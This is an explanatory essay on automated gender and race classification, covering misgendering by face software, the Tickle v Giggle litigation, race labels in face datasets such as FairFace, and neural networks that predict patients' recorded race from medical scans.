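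Several participants said they already changed their appearance to avoid being misgendered by people. One wore longer clothes or leaned forward to hide his chest, and another angled his jaw in photographs to look more masculine. Software that judges gender by appearance would give them another reason to do this. The researchers recruited participants mainly through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centers, so the interviews explain the concerns well but can't show how common they are. Participants were also mostly responding to imagined situations.

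It is hard to say how much harm software does when it misgenders someone. Hamidi and colleagues cite a US survey in which 41% of transgender respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 56% of those whose coworkers regularly misgendered them. Misgendering may not explain the difference, because people who are misgendered at work often face other mistreatment there too. Keyes cites research linking misgendering by people to lower self-esteem and feeling more stigmatized. None of this research measures the effect of misgendering by software, which might hurt less because no person is being hostile, or more because the software can repeat the mistake wherever it is used.

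The harm is clearer where a label controls what someone can do. Researchers have proposed putting gender classifiers at bathroom doors to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters. Keyes points out that the operator might check the person's identity documents, make them leave or call the police, who have a record of violence against transgender people. In 2019 some Berlin ticket machines used a gender classifier to give women a discount for International Women's Day, as VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports. If a machine labeled a woman male, she would presumably have had to pay full price or find staff.

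Keyes argues that errors concentrated on one group amount to discrimination, and that transgender people already face similar errors from doctors, officials and strangers. One could object that every classifier makes mistakes and that transgender people are a small part of the population. This objection is stronger when the software is used to study film casts than when it controls entry to a bathroom, because its accuracy on everyone else doesn't help a person who is wrongly shut out.

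A correct label can also be welcome. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a trans woman who posted a smiling selfie on a day when she was struggling with dysphoria, the distress some people feel about their gendered body or how others treat it. The services gave her labels such as "lady" and "girl", which she might have found affirming. Another trans woman wrote that someone at a store had called her "sir" even though she had spent an hour getting ready. The Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai services misgendered her too.

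### Could the software be measuring sex?

Men's and women's faces differ on average, for example in the jaw, the brow and facial hair. A defender of gender classifiers can argue that the software detects these physical differences and so measures sex, even if the vendor calls it gender. On this view, calling a trans man "female" is not an error, and the software can label a non-binary person correctly because they too have a sex. Critics who test the software against gender identity would then be faulting it for not doing something it was never meant to do.

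The argument deserves a serious test. The four classifiers matched the hashtag for about 98% of the #man and #woman photographs, which would be impossible if faces carried no information about sex or gender. But sex, gender identity and perceived gender agree for most people, so high accuracy on the general public can't show which of them the software measures. Imagine 10,000 people, 50 of whom are transgender. Suppose a classifier is right about 98% of the others and labels 79% of the transgender people by their gender and 21% by their sex at birth. Its accuracy would be

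(0.98 × 9,950 + 0.79 × 50) / 10,000 ≈ 97.9% for gender, and

(0.98 × 9,950 + 0.21 × 50) / 10,000 ≈ 97.6% for sex at birth.

A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. Finding out what the classifier measures requires looking at its results for people whose sex and gender differ.

Scheuerman and colleagues counted 2,800 labels from four classifiers for the #transwoman and #transman photographs. Of these, 2,210 (79%) matched the person's gender and 590 (21%) matched their sex at birth. If the software is supposed to measure sex at birth, it was wrong about these people almost four times in five, which is much worse than guessing. The hashtags are imperfect, but their errors are unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

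A defender could instead make the weaker claim that the software measures a person's current physical characteristics. Hormones change the face, so the software might label a trans woman who takes estrogen "female" because of her physical features, and it might give the same label to a trans man who has not taken testosterone. This claim fits the numbers better and has some support from Muthukumar and colleagues' experiments, which linked the classifier's labels to facial structure and not to hair length.

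However, the classifier in those experiments also relied on makeup, which does not change a person's sex. A measure of bodily sex has poor discriminant validity if it is affected by cosmetics or the background of a photograph.

Some results from the Instagram photographs are hard to explain simply. Microsoft's service misclassified a bearded trans man who was holding a syringe, apparently for his testosterone injection. Clarifai's classifier was 95% confident in the wrong label for a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket. In an earlier trial, IBM's software labeled a man in drag female and Microsoft's labeled him male. We can't tell from a single photograph which feature caused an error, but the drag example shows that two products sold for the same purpose applied different rules.

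The companies' descriptions give little support to the idea that these classifiers measure sex. Clarifai referred to appearance. Amazon tells Rekognition customers that the label is based on how a face looks in a particular image and does not indicate gender identity. A company that wanted to measure sex would need training labels from medical or birth records, not annotators' votes. Most plausibly, these classifiers estimate perceived gender, which depends partly on the body and partly on makeup and clothes. Estimating perceived gender can be reasonable, but the estimate should not be used to decide who counts as a woman.

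### Tickle v Giggle

Giggle was a women-only social app run by an Australian company. Its founder, Sall Grover, wanted to give women a refuge from online harassment by men. New users uploaded a selfie, and the company used a gender classifier from Kairos to decide whether to admit them. The trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024), shows how differently the people involved understood the classifier's result.

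Grover told the court she had taken the product's "gender detection" to mean detecting biological sex. She considered it "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day". She said she selected an accuracy level of 94%, which kept out most men while reducing the chance of rejecting women who uploaded poor photographs. Customers can't choose how accurate a classifier is, so the 94% was probably a threshold on its confidence score.

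Roxanne Tickle is a transgender woman. The state of Queensland reissued her birth certificate with a female marker in 2020. She uploaded a selfie in February 2021, and the software admitted her. Bromwich found no proof that anyone at Giggle looked at the picture then. In September or early October, Grover most likely reviewed the same selfie, decided that it showed a man and blocked the account. Tickle asked several times to be let back in, without success.

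The software was wrong by Grover's definition, because it admitted someone whose sex at birth was male, but right according to Tickle's gender and her current birth certificate. Grover looked at the same face the software had accepted and reached the opposite conclusion. This was not unusual, since Giggle removed a substantial number of people whom the software had accepted, according to the appeal judges' account of the facts in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (Perry, Abraham and Kennett, 2026).

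The software could also turn away women whom Grover wanted to admit, though the judgments give no rate for these rejections. Rejected users saw a message telling them to try again, and Giggle was not notified. Grover testified that staff reviewed the photographs of people who complained by email, but also that staff routinely deleted or ignored emails because so many were abusive. Owens and colleagues later found that Kairos was least accurate on Black women, so the risk of rejection was not confined to transgender women.

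In August 2024 Bromwich ruled that Giggle and Grover had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like cisgender women, which put transgender women at a disadvantage. He awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars but rejected her claim of direct discrimination because she had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender.

Both sides appealed, and Tickle won. In May 2026 Perry and colleagues held that direct discrimination did not require such knowledge, because the law's definition of gender identity includes appearance. They found that Grover and Giggle had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, by excluding her and then by refusing to readmit her, and raised the award to 20,000 dollars. They also rejected the defense that a women-only app was a permitted measure to promote equality between men and women. That exception can excuse treating men and women differently,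 but not discrimination based on gender identity.

On September 10, 2026, the High Court of Australia refused permission for a further appeal. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) reports the refusal and calls it disappointing. The May ruling is narrower than a general ban on single-sex services. Perry and colleagues stressed that the law contains exemptions, including one for services that by their nature can be provided only to one sex, and that nobody had relied on them in this case. The courts ruled on Grover and Giggle's decision to exclude a woman because of how she looked, not on whether the software was accurate.

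### The companies that stopped

By the time of the trial, three large American companies had withdrawn gender labels from their general-purpose services. Google had never sold a separate gender classifier, but its image labeling had returned "lady" for a trans man with long hair and red lipstick. In February 2020, Google told customers that it would replace labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person". It said that gender can't be inferred from appearance and cited its policy of avoiding unfair bias.

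In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He objected to the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM's gender classifier was among the products withdrawn, but Krishna's letter was about policing and racial justice, not about whether software could recognize gender.

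Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the gender label in its face service, along with labels for age, emotion, hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers kept it for another year. The company said the labels could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app that describes people and surroundings to blind users. Microsoft therefore still saw some use for the labels, and objected mainly to what customers might do with them.

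In 2019, Scheuerman and colleagues suggested labeling visible features, such as a beard or makeup, instead of gender. A cosmetics company, for example, would reach its customers better by looking for makeup than by looking for women, since some men wear makeup and many women don't. This would not suit everyone who buys gender labels, because a researcher who wants to know how often women speak in films can't find out by detecting makeup.

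Amazon, Face++ and Kairos were still selling gender classification when Owens and colleagues finished testing them in May 2023. Amazon's documentation advises against using the labels for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services, which would rule out a system like Giggle's. But this is only advice, and the European Union's ban on inferring certain sensitive characteristics from biometric data does not cover sex or gender. Developers can also classify gender without using a vendor, by downloading free software such as DeepFace.

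## Race categories in face datasets

Face datasets with race labels differ even in how many race categories they use, whereas almost all those with gender labels have the same two categories. Developers use these datasets to train classifiers and test them for bias, so the categories determine which races a classifier can assign and which groups a fairness test can compare.

### FairFace and its seven races

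*FairFace* (2019), by Kärkkäinen and Joo, describes a dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They built it because existing datasets consisted mainly of white people, and classifiers trained on them were less accurate for everyone else. They began with race categories from the US Census Bureau, then split the Asian category and added a Middle Eastern one because these groups "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of either group. The final categories were White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The Census Bureau treated Latino as an ethnicity whose members could be of any race, but Kärkkäinen and Joo treated it as a race that people can judge from a face.

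Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled each face, and nobody asked the people in the pictures how they would label themselves. If at least two workers agreed, the researchers recorded their answer as "ground truth", the engineers' term for the correct answer. If all three disagreed, three new workers tried, and the researchers discarded the picture if the new workers did not agree either. The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand every face for which its prediction differed from the workers' label.

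This procedure makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes some of the people whose race is hardest to judge. The recheck covered only the labels that the classifier contradicted, so mistakes the classifier had learned from the workers would have remained.

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their race classifier on photographs from Twitter, news sites and protests, which Mechanical Turk workers had labeled. It matched the workers' label for 92.8% of White faces, 81.5% of Black faces and 76.4% of East Asian faces, but only 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino faces. Their abstract claims that accuracy is consistent across races, which fits their gender classifier but not their race classifier.

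More training data did not help with Latino faces. A version of the race classifier trained on 9,000 images matched 28.1% of the Latino labels, slightly more than the full version did, although the larger training set raised accuracy on East Asian faces from 64.1% to 76.4%. The gender classifier matched the workers' labels on 97.1% of the Latino faces, so bad photographs can't explain the result. More likely, there is no typical Latino face to learn, because Latin Americans have Indigenous, European, African and Asian ancestors in many combinations. The workers may also have relied on clues outside the face.

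In the 2021 version of their FairFace paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that annotators' judgments are subjective. Other researchers still use these judgments as correct answers. *FineFACE* (2024) lists FairFace among the standard fairness benchmarks, and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) uses FairFace's race labels to score models that take both images and text.

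### Who decides in other datasets

Other datasets have different categories and different ways of assigning them.

| Dataset | Race categories | Who assigned them |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Three online workers per face |
| 10K US Adult Faces | White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, other | Twelve online workers per face |
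| PubFig | White, Asian, Black, Indian | A classifier |
| MORPH | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, other | Public records, corrected by researchers |

An Iranian woman could be labeled Middle Eastern in FairFace, but in PubFig she would have to be labeled White, Asian, Black or Indian. In MORPH, the public records listed 33 people as different races in different pictures. The researchers assigned some of them the race that appeared in at least half of their records. For others, they looked at the photographs and chose a race if there was wide agreement. They put the rest, including some people of mixed race, in "other".

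MORPH is unusual in explaining its race labels. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases found through 277 computing papers on facial analysis. Thirty-three of the databases had a gender label for each image, and 15 of those also had a race label. Only six of the 15 described how people had assigned the race labels, and only three of those six also cited a source for their categories. Four of the 33 described how the gender labels were assigned.

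Scheuerman and colleagues found no consistent scheme for race, although the gender categories were nearly always male and female. The Radboud Faces Database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs, used the old terms "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and described them as covering all the major races in the world.

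When researchers don't document how they assigned the race labels in a dataset, someone who uses those labels to test a classifier can't tell what a mismatch between a label and a prediction means. The researchers may still have followed a sensible procedure without writing it down.

### Four classifiers and the same faces

Even when datasets share category names, their annotators may apply them differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with four datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW), using four categories that all of them share (Black, White, Asian and South Asian). They trained one classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn the rules its annotators had followed, and then ran all four classifiers on the same faces.

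On average, each classifier did worse on the other datasets than on the one it was trained on, although the FairFace and LAOFIW classifiers did slightly better on some of the others. The BFW classifier matched 90.3% of BFW's labels but an average of only 72.2% of the other datasets' labels. The FairFace and LAOFIW classifiers dropped the fewest percentage points, with FairFace's falling from 85.7% to 81.0%. Random guessing among four categories would match about 25% of labels, so the datasets clearly have much in common.

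To see which categories the classifiers agreed on, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.78 means that two classifiers agree on about 84% of faces, and 0.615 means about 71%. The table groups faces by each dataset's own labels and shows kappa for each category.

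| Category | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

On average, the classifiers agreed most on the Black category and least on the White category. The low average for White comes from BFW and FairFace, since on LAOFIW's faces the classifiers agreed about as well on White people as on Black people.

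Bad photographs don't fully explain the disagreements. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, and in every category the classifiers kept disagreeing about some people from one photograph to the next.

The classifiers might also have disagreed because each had seen too few kinds of faces, rather than because the annotators had followed different rules. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Although these classifiers had only a third of the data, those from the same dataset usually agreed with each other more than the four full classifiers did. On FairFace's faces, for example, the average kappa was 0.596 for classifiers from the same dataset and 0.549 for those from different datasets. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets contain conflicting rules. The evidence is suggestive, but the gap is small. Photographs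 from one source may also share lighting, poses or kinds of people, which would make classifiers trained on them agree for reasons unrelated to race.

Their last experiment used 298 faces from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less on Filipinos (0.47) and Sardinians (0.49). Agreement was far higher for Gambians (0.89) than for Ethiopians (0.58), and it was lowest for the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). The exact scores are uncertain because each group had only 27 to 49 pictures, which the researchers chose by hand.

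Khan and Fu suspect that agreement on the Black category is high because the datasets contain a narrow, stereotyped selection of Black people. If so, this agreement partly reflects a defect in the datasets. A dataset could have equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and South Asian faces but hardly any Ethiopian faces, and a fairness test on it would not reveal that a product failed on Ethiopians.

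### The case that race cannot be read from a face

These inconsistencies are more troubling if, as critics argue, faces don't have a correct race that better annotators could find. The critics' argument has three premises.

Racial categories depend on place and time. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) traces how they changed in the United States. The census had a "mulatto" category in 1870, added "quadroon" in 1890, dropped both in 1900, brought "mulatto" back in 1910 and dropped it for good in 1930. In 1922 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, on the grounds that he was not Caucasian. A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, on the grounds that he was not white, even though it accepted that he was Caucasian. A person of European descent who moves from Latin America to the United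 States can become Hispanic on arrival, though their face hasn't changed.

The second premise is that belonging to a race depends on ancestry and social treatment as well as looks. Under the "one-drop rule", an American with any known African ancestor counted as Black, however light their skin. Benthall and Haynes cite a study in which the way Americans identified their own race, and the way others classified them, changed after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare, though critics of the study attribute the changes to measurement error. The one-drop rule is stronger evidence because it explicitly made appearance irrelevant.

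The third premise is that people of one race differ widely in appearance and can resemble people of another. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin color in FairFace and found that this measure could not separate East Asian faces from White ones. Other features also overlap. Some people in northeastern India have features that are more common in East Asia, so a geographical definition would classify them as South Asian, while many annotators would call them East Asian.

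If all three premises are true, two people with indistinguishable faces can belong to different races, and one person's race can change when they cross a border. A photograph can therefore be evidence of someone's race but can't prove it, and a guess based on it can be wrong even with perfect cameras and software.

### The reply: perceived race is real

The best reply is to concede all of this and treat FairFace's labels as measurements of perceived race. A shop guard who follows a customer because of her race is responding to how she looks, and observers can judge that from a face. On this view, the labels are reasonable measurements, and the mistake is to call them the person's race.

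There is good evidence that appearance affects how people are treated. *Race Signaling Features* (Ma, Koltai and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of prison sentences by Irene Blair and colleagues. They found that, among both Black and white prisoners, those with more "Afrocentric" features received longer sentences, after accounting for criminal record and the seriousness of the crime. Prisoners one standard deviation above the average for these features received sentences seven to eight months longer than those one standard deviation below it.

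Observers' judgments also correlate with measurable features. In another study that Ma and colleagues describe, skin brightness, lip fullness, nose shape, hair texture and hair volume together explained nearly 90% of the variation in observers' judgments of how typically Black a face looked. The figure may be too high, because research assistants had judged hair texture and volume by eye, and a face's other features could have influenced their judgments.

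Agreement among annotators also supports the reply, though the level of agreement varies. Khan and Fu's classifiers could not have matched 72% to 81% of other datasets' labels if each group of annotators had been guessing. But Khan and Fu also cite research in which observers agreed less about people who were neither White nor Black, and another study in which observers' racial identity affected their judgments. A label for perceived race is therefore incomplete without information about who the annotators were. Workers hired online may perceive someone's race very differently from a landlord in Caracas or a police officer in Marseille.

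The sentencing study supports the reply, but it also shows a problem with using categories. Black and white prisoners received sentences of similar average length, so an audit comparing only these two groups would have found no disparity. The disparity appeared when researchers measured how strongly a face had certain features. If discrimination works this way, a score for those features would often be more useful than a label such as "Black".

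### Which kind of race for which question

Hanna and colleagues match kinds of race to research questions, using a scheme that goes beyond self-identified and perceived categories. The table follows their scheme and adds a last column that applies it to photographs.

| Kind of race | How to measure it | A question it suits | What a photograph provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in the person's own words | Open question | Political attitudes, friendships | A guess |
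| Box ticked on a form | Fixed list of options | Disease rates, population change | A guess |
| What others see at first sight | Observers classify on sight | Profiling in public places | A direct basis for judgment |
| What others infer from contact | Observers classify after hearing an accent or surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing | Part of the evidence |
| What the person thinks others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination | Very little |
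| Physical features | Skin color, hair, shape of nose or lips | Criminal justice, income gaps | A measurement, subject to lighting and pose |

A face dataset suits only some questions about race. FairFace could help researchers study whether moderators more often remove pictures of people who look Black. It would be a bad basis for estimating how many Black people have diabetes, because health statistics rely on the race people report for themselves.

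Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of race when possible, because results can depend on which one is used. They cite a comparison of five measures, each of which gave a different picture of inequality in the United States. A single question with five self-identified categories explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the other measures did. Perceived race is therefore not automatically the best measure, even for studying inequality.

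### People with more than one race

Since 2000, Americans have been able to mark more than one race on the census, but each face in FairFace has only one race label. If a man with a Korean mother and a white father identifies as both, neither "East Asian" nor "White" fully describes his identity. Critics of race inference are right in his case, and a larger training set would not help because each face would still have only one label.

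Defenders can answer that strangers may still see him as one or the other. That is a reasonable description of how people often behave, but recording a majority vote hides how much strangers disagree. Take Ana, the hypothetical woman with a Black Dominican father and a white mother. Suppose that 60% of potential annotators would call her Latino, 25% Black and 15% White. The probability that at least two of three random annotators choose Latino is

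0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The same calculation gives a 15.6% chance that Ana is labeled Black and a 6.1% chance that she is labeled White. There is a 13.5% chance that all three annotators choose differently. If three new annotators label her picture under the same rule in that case, her overall chances are 73.5% for Latino, 17.7% for Black and 6.9% for White, with a 1.8% chance that the researchers discard the picture.

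Ana's final label thus depends partly on luck, and users of the dataset can't tell it apart from one that everyone agreed on. Keeping all the votes would solve this problem for perceived race. Researchers could record her as 60% Latino, 25% Black and 15% White, where each percentage is the share of observers who would choose that category. These percentages would not show how she identifies or what her ancestry is.

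### Brazil's quota panels

In Brazil, someone's perceived race can decide whether they get a university place. A 2012 law reserves half of the places at federal universities for students from public schools. Within that half, it sets aside places for applicants who are *preto* (Black), *pardo* (brown or mixed) or Indigenous, in proportion to each group's share of the state's population. Applicants declare their own race, but after complaints of fraud, many universities set up panels to check declarations by applicants who say they are *preto* or *pardo*. The panels generally consider skin color, hair and facial features, and ignore ancestry. In 2017 the Supreme Court approved similar checks for quotas in government jobs.

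Defenders of the panels make a serious argument that racial prejudice in Brazil mostly responds to how people look, so a white-looking applicant with a Black grandmother has not faced the disadvantage the quota is meant to correct. Under the American one-drop rule, that applicant could have counted as Black. This difference confirms the critics' premise that race varies by place, but it weakens their second premise, because Brazil defines membership by appearance for the quotas. It makes little sense to object that a panel has overlooked someone's true race if the rule concerns only how others see them.

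The panels can be unreliable. In 2007, when the University of Brasília still judged applicants from photographs, it accepted one identical twin as Black and rejected the other. It reversed the rejection after an appeal and later replaced the photographs with interviews. Most disputes arise at the border between *pardo* and white, where observers are least useful. Khan and Fu cite work by the sociologist Edward Telles, who studied racial ambiguity in Brazil and found that observers agreed more about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned ones. Telles also found that signs of education affected observers' judgments, so a panel might see a well-dressed applicant as whiter.

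A classifier would not be a good replacement for the panel. It would always give the same answer for the same picture, but it could still classify two pictures of one person, or of identical twins, differently. None of the four datasets in the table above has a *pardo* category, so a developer would need Brazilian judges to label new photographs, and the software would copy their disagreements and prejudices. A panel can at least meet the applicant and give reasons for its decision.

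Judging perceived race can be legitimate, as the quotas show, but it may still be too inaccurate for decisions about individual applicants, who can lose a university place over one wrong label.

### Finding segregated groups without naming races

Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequalities, because race is correlated with income, housing and much else. But they also argue that using racial labels to correct for this will reinforce categories they consider inherently unequal. They propose using software to find groups of people who live apart from one another, and protecting those groups instead.

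The method begins with a list of yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, class and national origin. For each neighborhood, the software adds up the residents' lists and scales the total, which gives a profile of the neighborhood. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of facts that varies most between neighborhoods. If *x* is a person's list of facts and *w* the list of weights, the person's score is

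*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and a threshold on this score divides people into two groups. A similar procedure can find groups that are separated in a social network instead of in space. Developers could then use the groups as they now use races, for example by checking that a lender's software approves creditworthy people in both at the same rate.

In a city where dark-skinned, poor residents live on one side and light-skinned, rich residents on the other, the groups produced by Benthall and Haynes's method would look much like races. The groups would change if the city became less segregated. They think the method might reveal forms of discrimination that have no official category yet. But Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested it, and they acknowledge that the groups might not correspond to recognizable races.

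The method could easily miss race. If neighborhoods differ most by income, it will mainly separate rich people from poor people. A Black doctor in a rich neighborhood would be placed in the privileged group, and a test that compared the two groups would not detect a lender's discrimination against her. Researchers would need racial labels to check for this problem, and the method was supposed to avoid using them.

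Hanna and colleagues agree with much of Benthall and Haynes's diagnosis but not with this solution. They point out that groups based on where people live may make little sense in a study of courts, schools or employers, where race works differently. They also expect people to treat any race-like measure as race, as customers do with genetic ancestry results even though genomics researchers warn them not to.

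The proposal also needs information about appearance, which Benthall and Haynes suggest could come from photographs. It would therefore label features such as skin color instead of races. This is an improvement in some ways, since features are easier to define, but it would still involve analyzing people's faces.

### Does labeling make race seem natural?

Benthall and Haynes's deeper worry is that racial labels reify race, making a product of history and politics seem like a natural property of the body. Face datasets are an obvious place for this to happen. Kärkkäinen and Joo write that their annotators judged "physical race", and they call the majority's answer ground truth. A developer who downloads FairFace gets each picture with a label such as "Latino", and no indication that three annotators chose the label or that the census treated it differently.

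Khan and Fu add that rich countries produce most datasets and so export their own racial categories. A Brazilian company that uses an American dataset also gets American ideas about who is Black. *Facecraft* makes a related criticism of psychology experiments in which researchers treat faces with particular features as straightforward representatives of a race. The researchers may intend to study racism, but they take for granted that races exist in the faces.

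It is plausible that using labeled face datasets leads people to believe race is physical, but this is hard to test. These works show that researchers describe race as if it were physical. They do not measure whether the datasets cause that belief, which is much older than computer vision. Refusing to label also has a drawback, because without some record of race or appearance, nobody could have shown that commercial gender classifiers failed most often on darker-skinned women.

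A more modest remedy is to keep the racial labels but record who assigned each one, when and under what circumstances, as Benthall and Haynes recommend. For FairFace, this would mean replacing "race: Latino" with something like "two of three online workers chose Latino in 2019". The longer entry is less convenient, but it is harder to mistake for a fact about the person's body.

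## Predicting patients' recorded race from X-rays

Strangers assigned FairFace's race labels, whereas hospitals often ask patients for their race and can link the answers to millions of scans. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used such records to train neural networks to predict a patient's race from a scan alone. The networks were very accurate, which surprised the researchers because radiologists generally believe that scans don't show a patient's race.

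### Nine datasets and their labels

Three of the nine datasets contain about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients, from a Boston hospital, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta. The other six contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of necks and hands.

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and they used the race that patients had reported, as it appears in their records. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, used data from the same Boston hospital and gave each patient the race recorded most often across their admissions, which implies that a patient's entries sometimes differ.

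For chest X-rays, the networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and Native Americans because there were too few. These exclusions probably made the task easier, since FairFace's race classifier did worst on the Latino category.

### What the area under the curve measures

The study reports accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient who isn't Black. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

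Suppose three Black patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other patients score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a Black patient with one of the others, and the Black patient scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The curve in the name shows how the share of Black patients correctly labeled rises with the share of others wrongly labeled as the threshold falls. The percentage of correct labels depends on the threshold and on the share of patients who are Black, so an AUC of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of labels are right.

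| Scan | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, tested on the same dataset | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, tested on another hospital's dataset | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT, tested on the same dataset | 0.96 |
| Chest CT, tested on other datasets | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |

The comparison with radiologists is less rigorous. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that radiologists cannot detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray. This is probably right, but the main paper doesn't report a test of how accurately radiologists can guess patients' race. Radiologists also don't train for this task, whereas the networks were trained on many thousands of labeled X-rays.

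### Blurred, cropped and filtered images

Gichoya and colleagues degraded the Boston X-rays to find out which part of the image mattered. Shrinking them to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

The researchers also used filters that remove either fine texture or broad shapes. With the broad shapes removed, the networks still predicted race well from images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays.

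In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. When they blanked out any one square, the network still distinguished White patients from others with an AUC of about 0.9. When they gave it only one square, the AUC ranged from 0.60 for the bottom middle to 0.88 for the top middle. Information about recorded race is therefore spread across the image, though not evenly.

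These tests show that the networks don't depend on one obvious mark, such as a label in the corner. Gichoya and colleagues say they could not isolate what the networks do use.

### Shortcut learning

One possibility is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a signal that is correlated with the label in the data but is not what the label means. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another, a model can score well by recognizing the hospital, but it will fail wherever hospital and disease are not linked in that way.

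A network trained to predict race might similarly rely on how staff took the X-ray. The main medical worry is that a network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut.

### Body differences

Racial groups in the United States differ on average in some bodily measurements, but those that Gichoya and colleagues tested explain little of the networks' accuracy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. Breast density and age together predicted it with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms.

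The networks might have been using bone density, since Black Americans have denser bones on average and bone appears bright on an X-ray. When the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95, although some information about bone may have remained. They also considered whether the networks were detecting the effects of hardship on the body. If these effects build up over a lifetime, race should be easier to predict in older patients, but age made no appreciable difference.

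These results count against each measurement as the whole explanation. They can't exclude a combination of many small differences in the body.

Self-reported race can also be predicted from microscope slides of tissue, though much less accurately than from chest X-rays. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.3 million slides from a New York health system and found an average AUC of 0.66 across 25 organs. The AUC was highest for skin (0.79), where pigment is a plausible cause. But it was almost as high for the stomach (0.78), which skin pigment can't explain, and close to chance for the pancreas (0.53). Chen and colleagues warn that being able to predict race from slides doesn't by itself show what makes the prediction possible. Even for skin, doctors may take biopsies for different reasons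 in different groups.

### Disease rates

Black and white patients in the United States have different rates of some diseases, so a network might predict race from signs of illness. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by predicting race from the diagnoses alone, which gave an AUC of at most 0.61. Adding age, sex and body build raised it only to about 0.65. The image networks also predicted race well when the X-rays showed no disease, with an AUC of 0.95 for Black patients.

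One result suggests that disease may matter more than the other tests indicate. When the researchers trained a network on data with equal disease rates across races, its AUC for Black patients fell to 0.75. They don't discuss this drop in the main text. A smaller training set might account for some of it, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images.

### Scanner settings

An X-ray's gray tones depend on the machine's voltage and exposure as well as on the patient. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues counted how many pixels of each gray tone an image contained, ignoring where the pixels were (*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, 2023). Their best model reportedly predicted whether a patient was Black from these counts alone, with an AUC of 0.77. The accuracy and AUC reported for that model look swapped, because the other models on the same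 data had AUCs of about 0.7. Either way, the gray tones contain some information about race, though far less than the full image.

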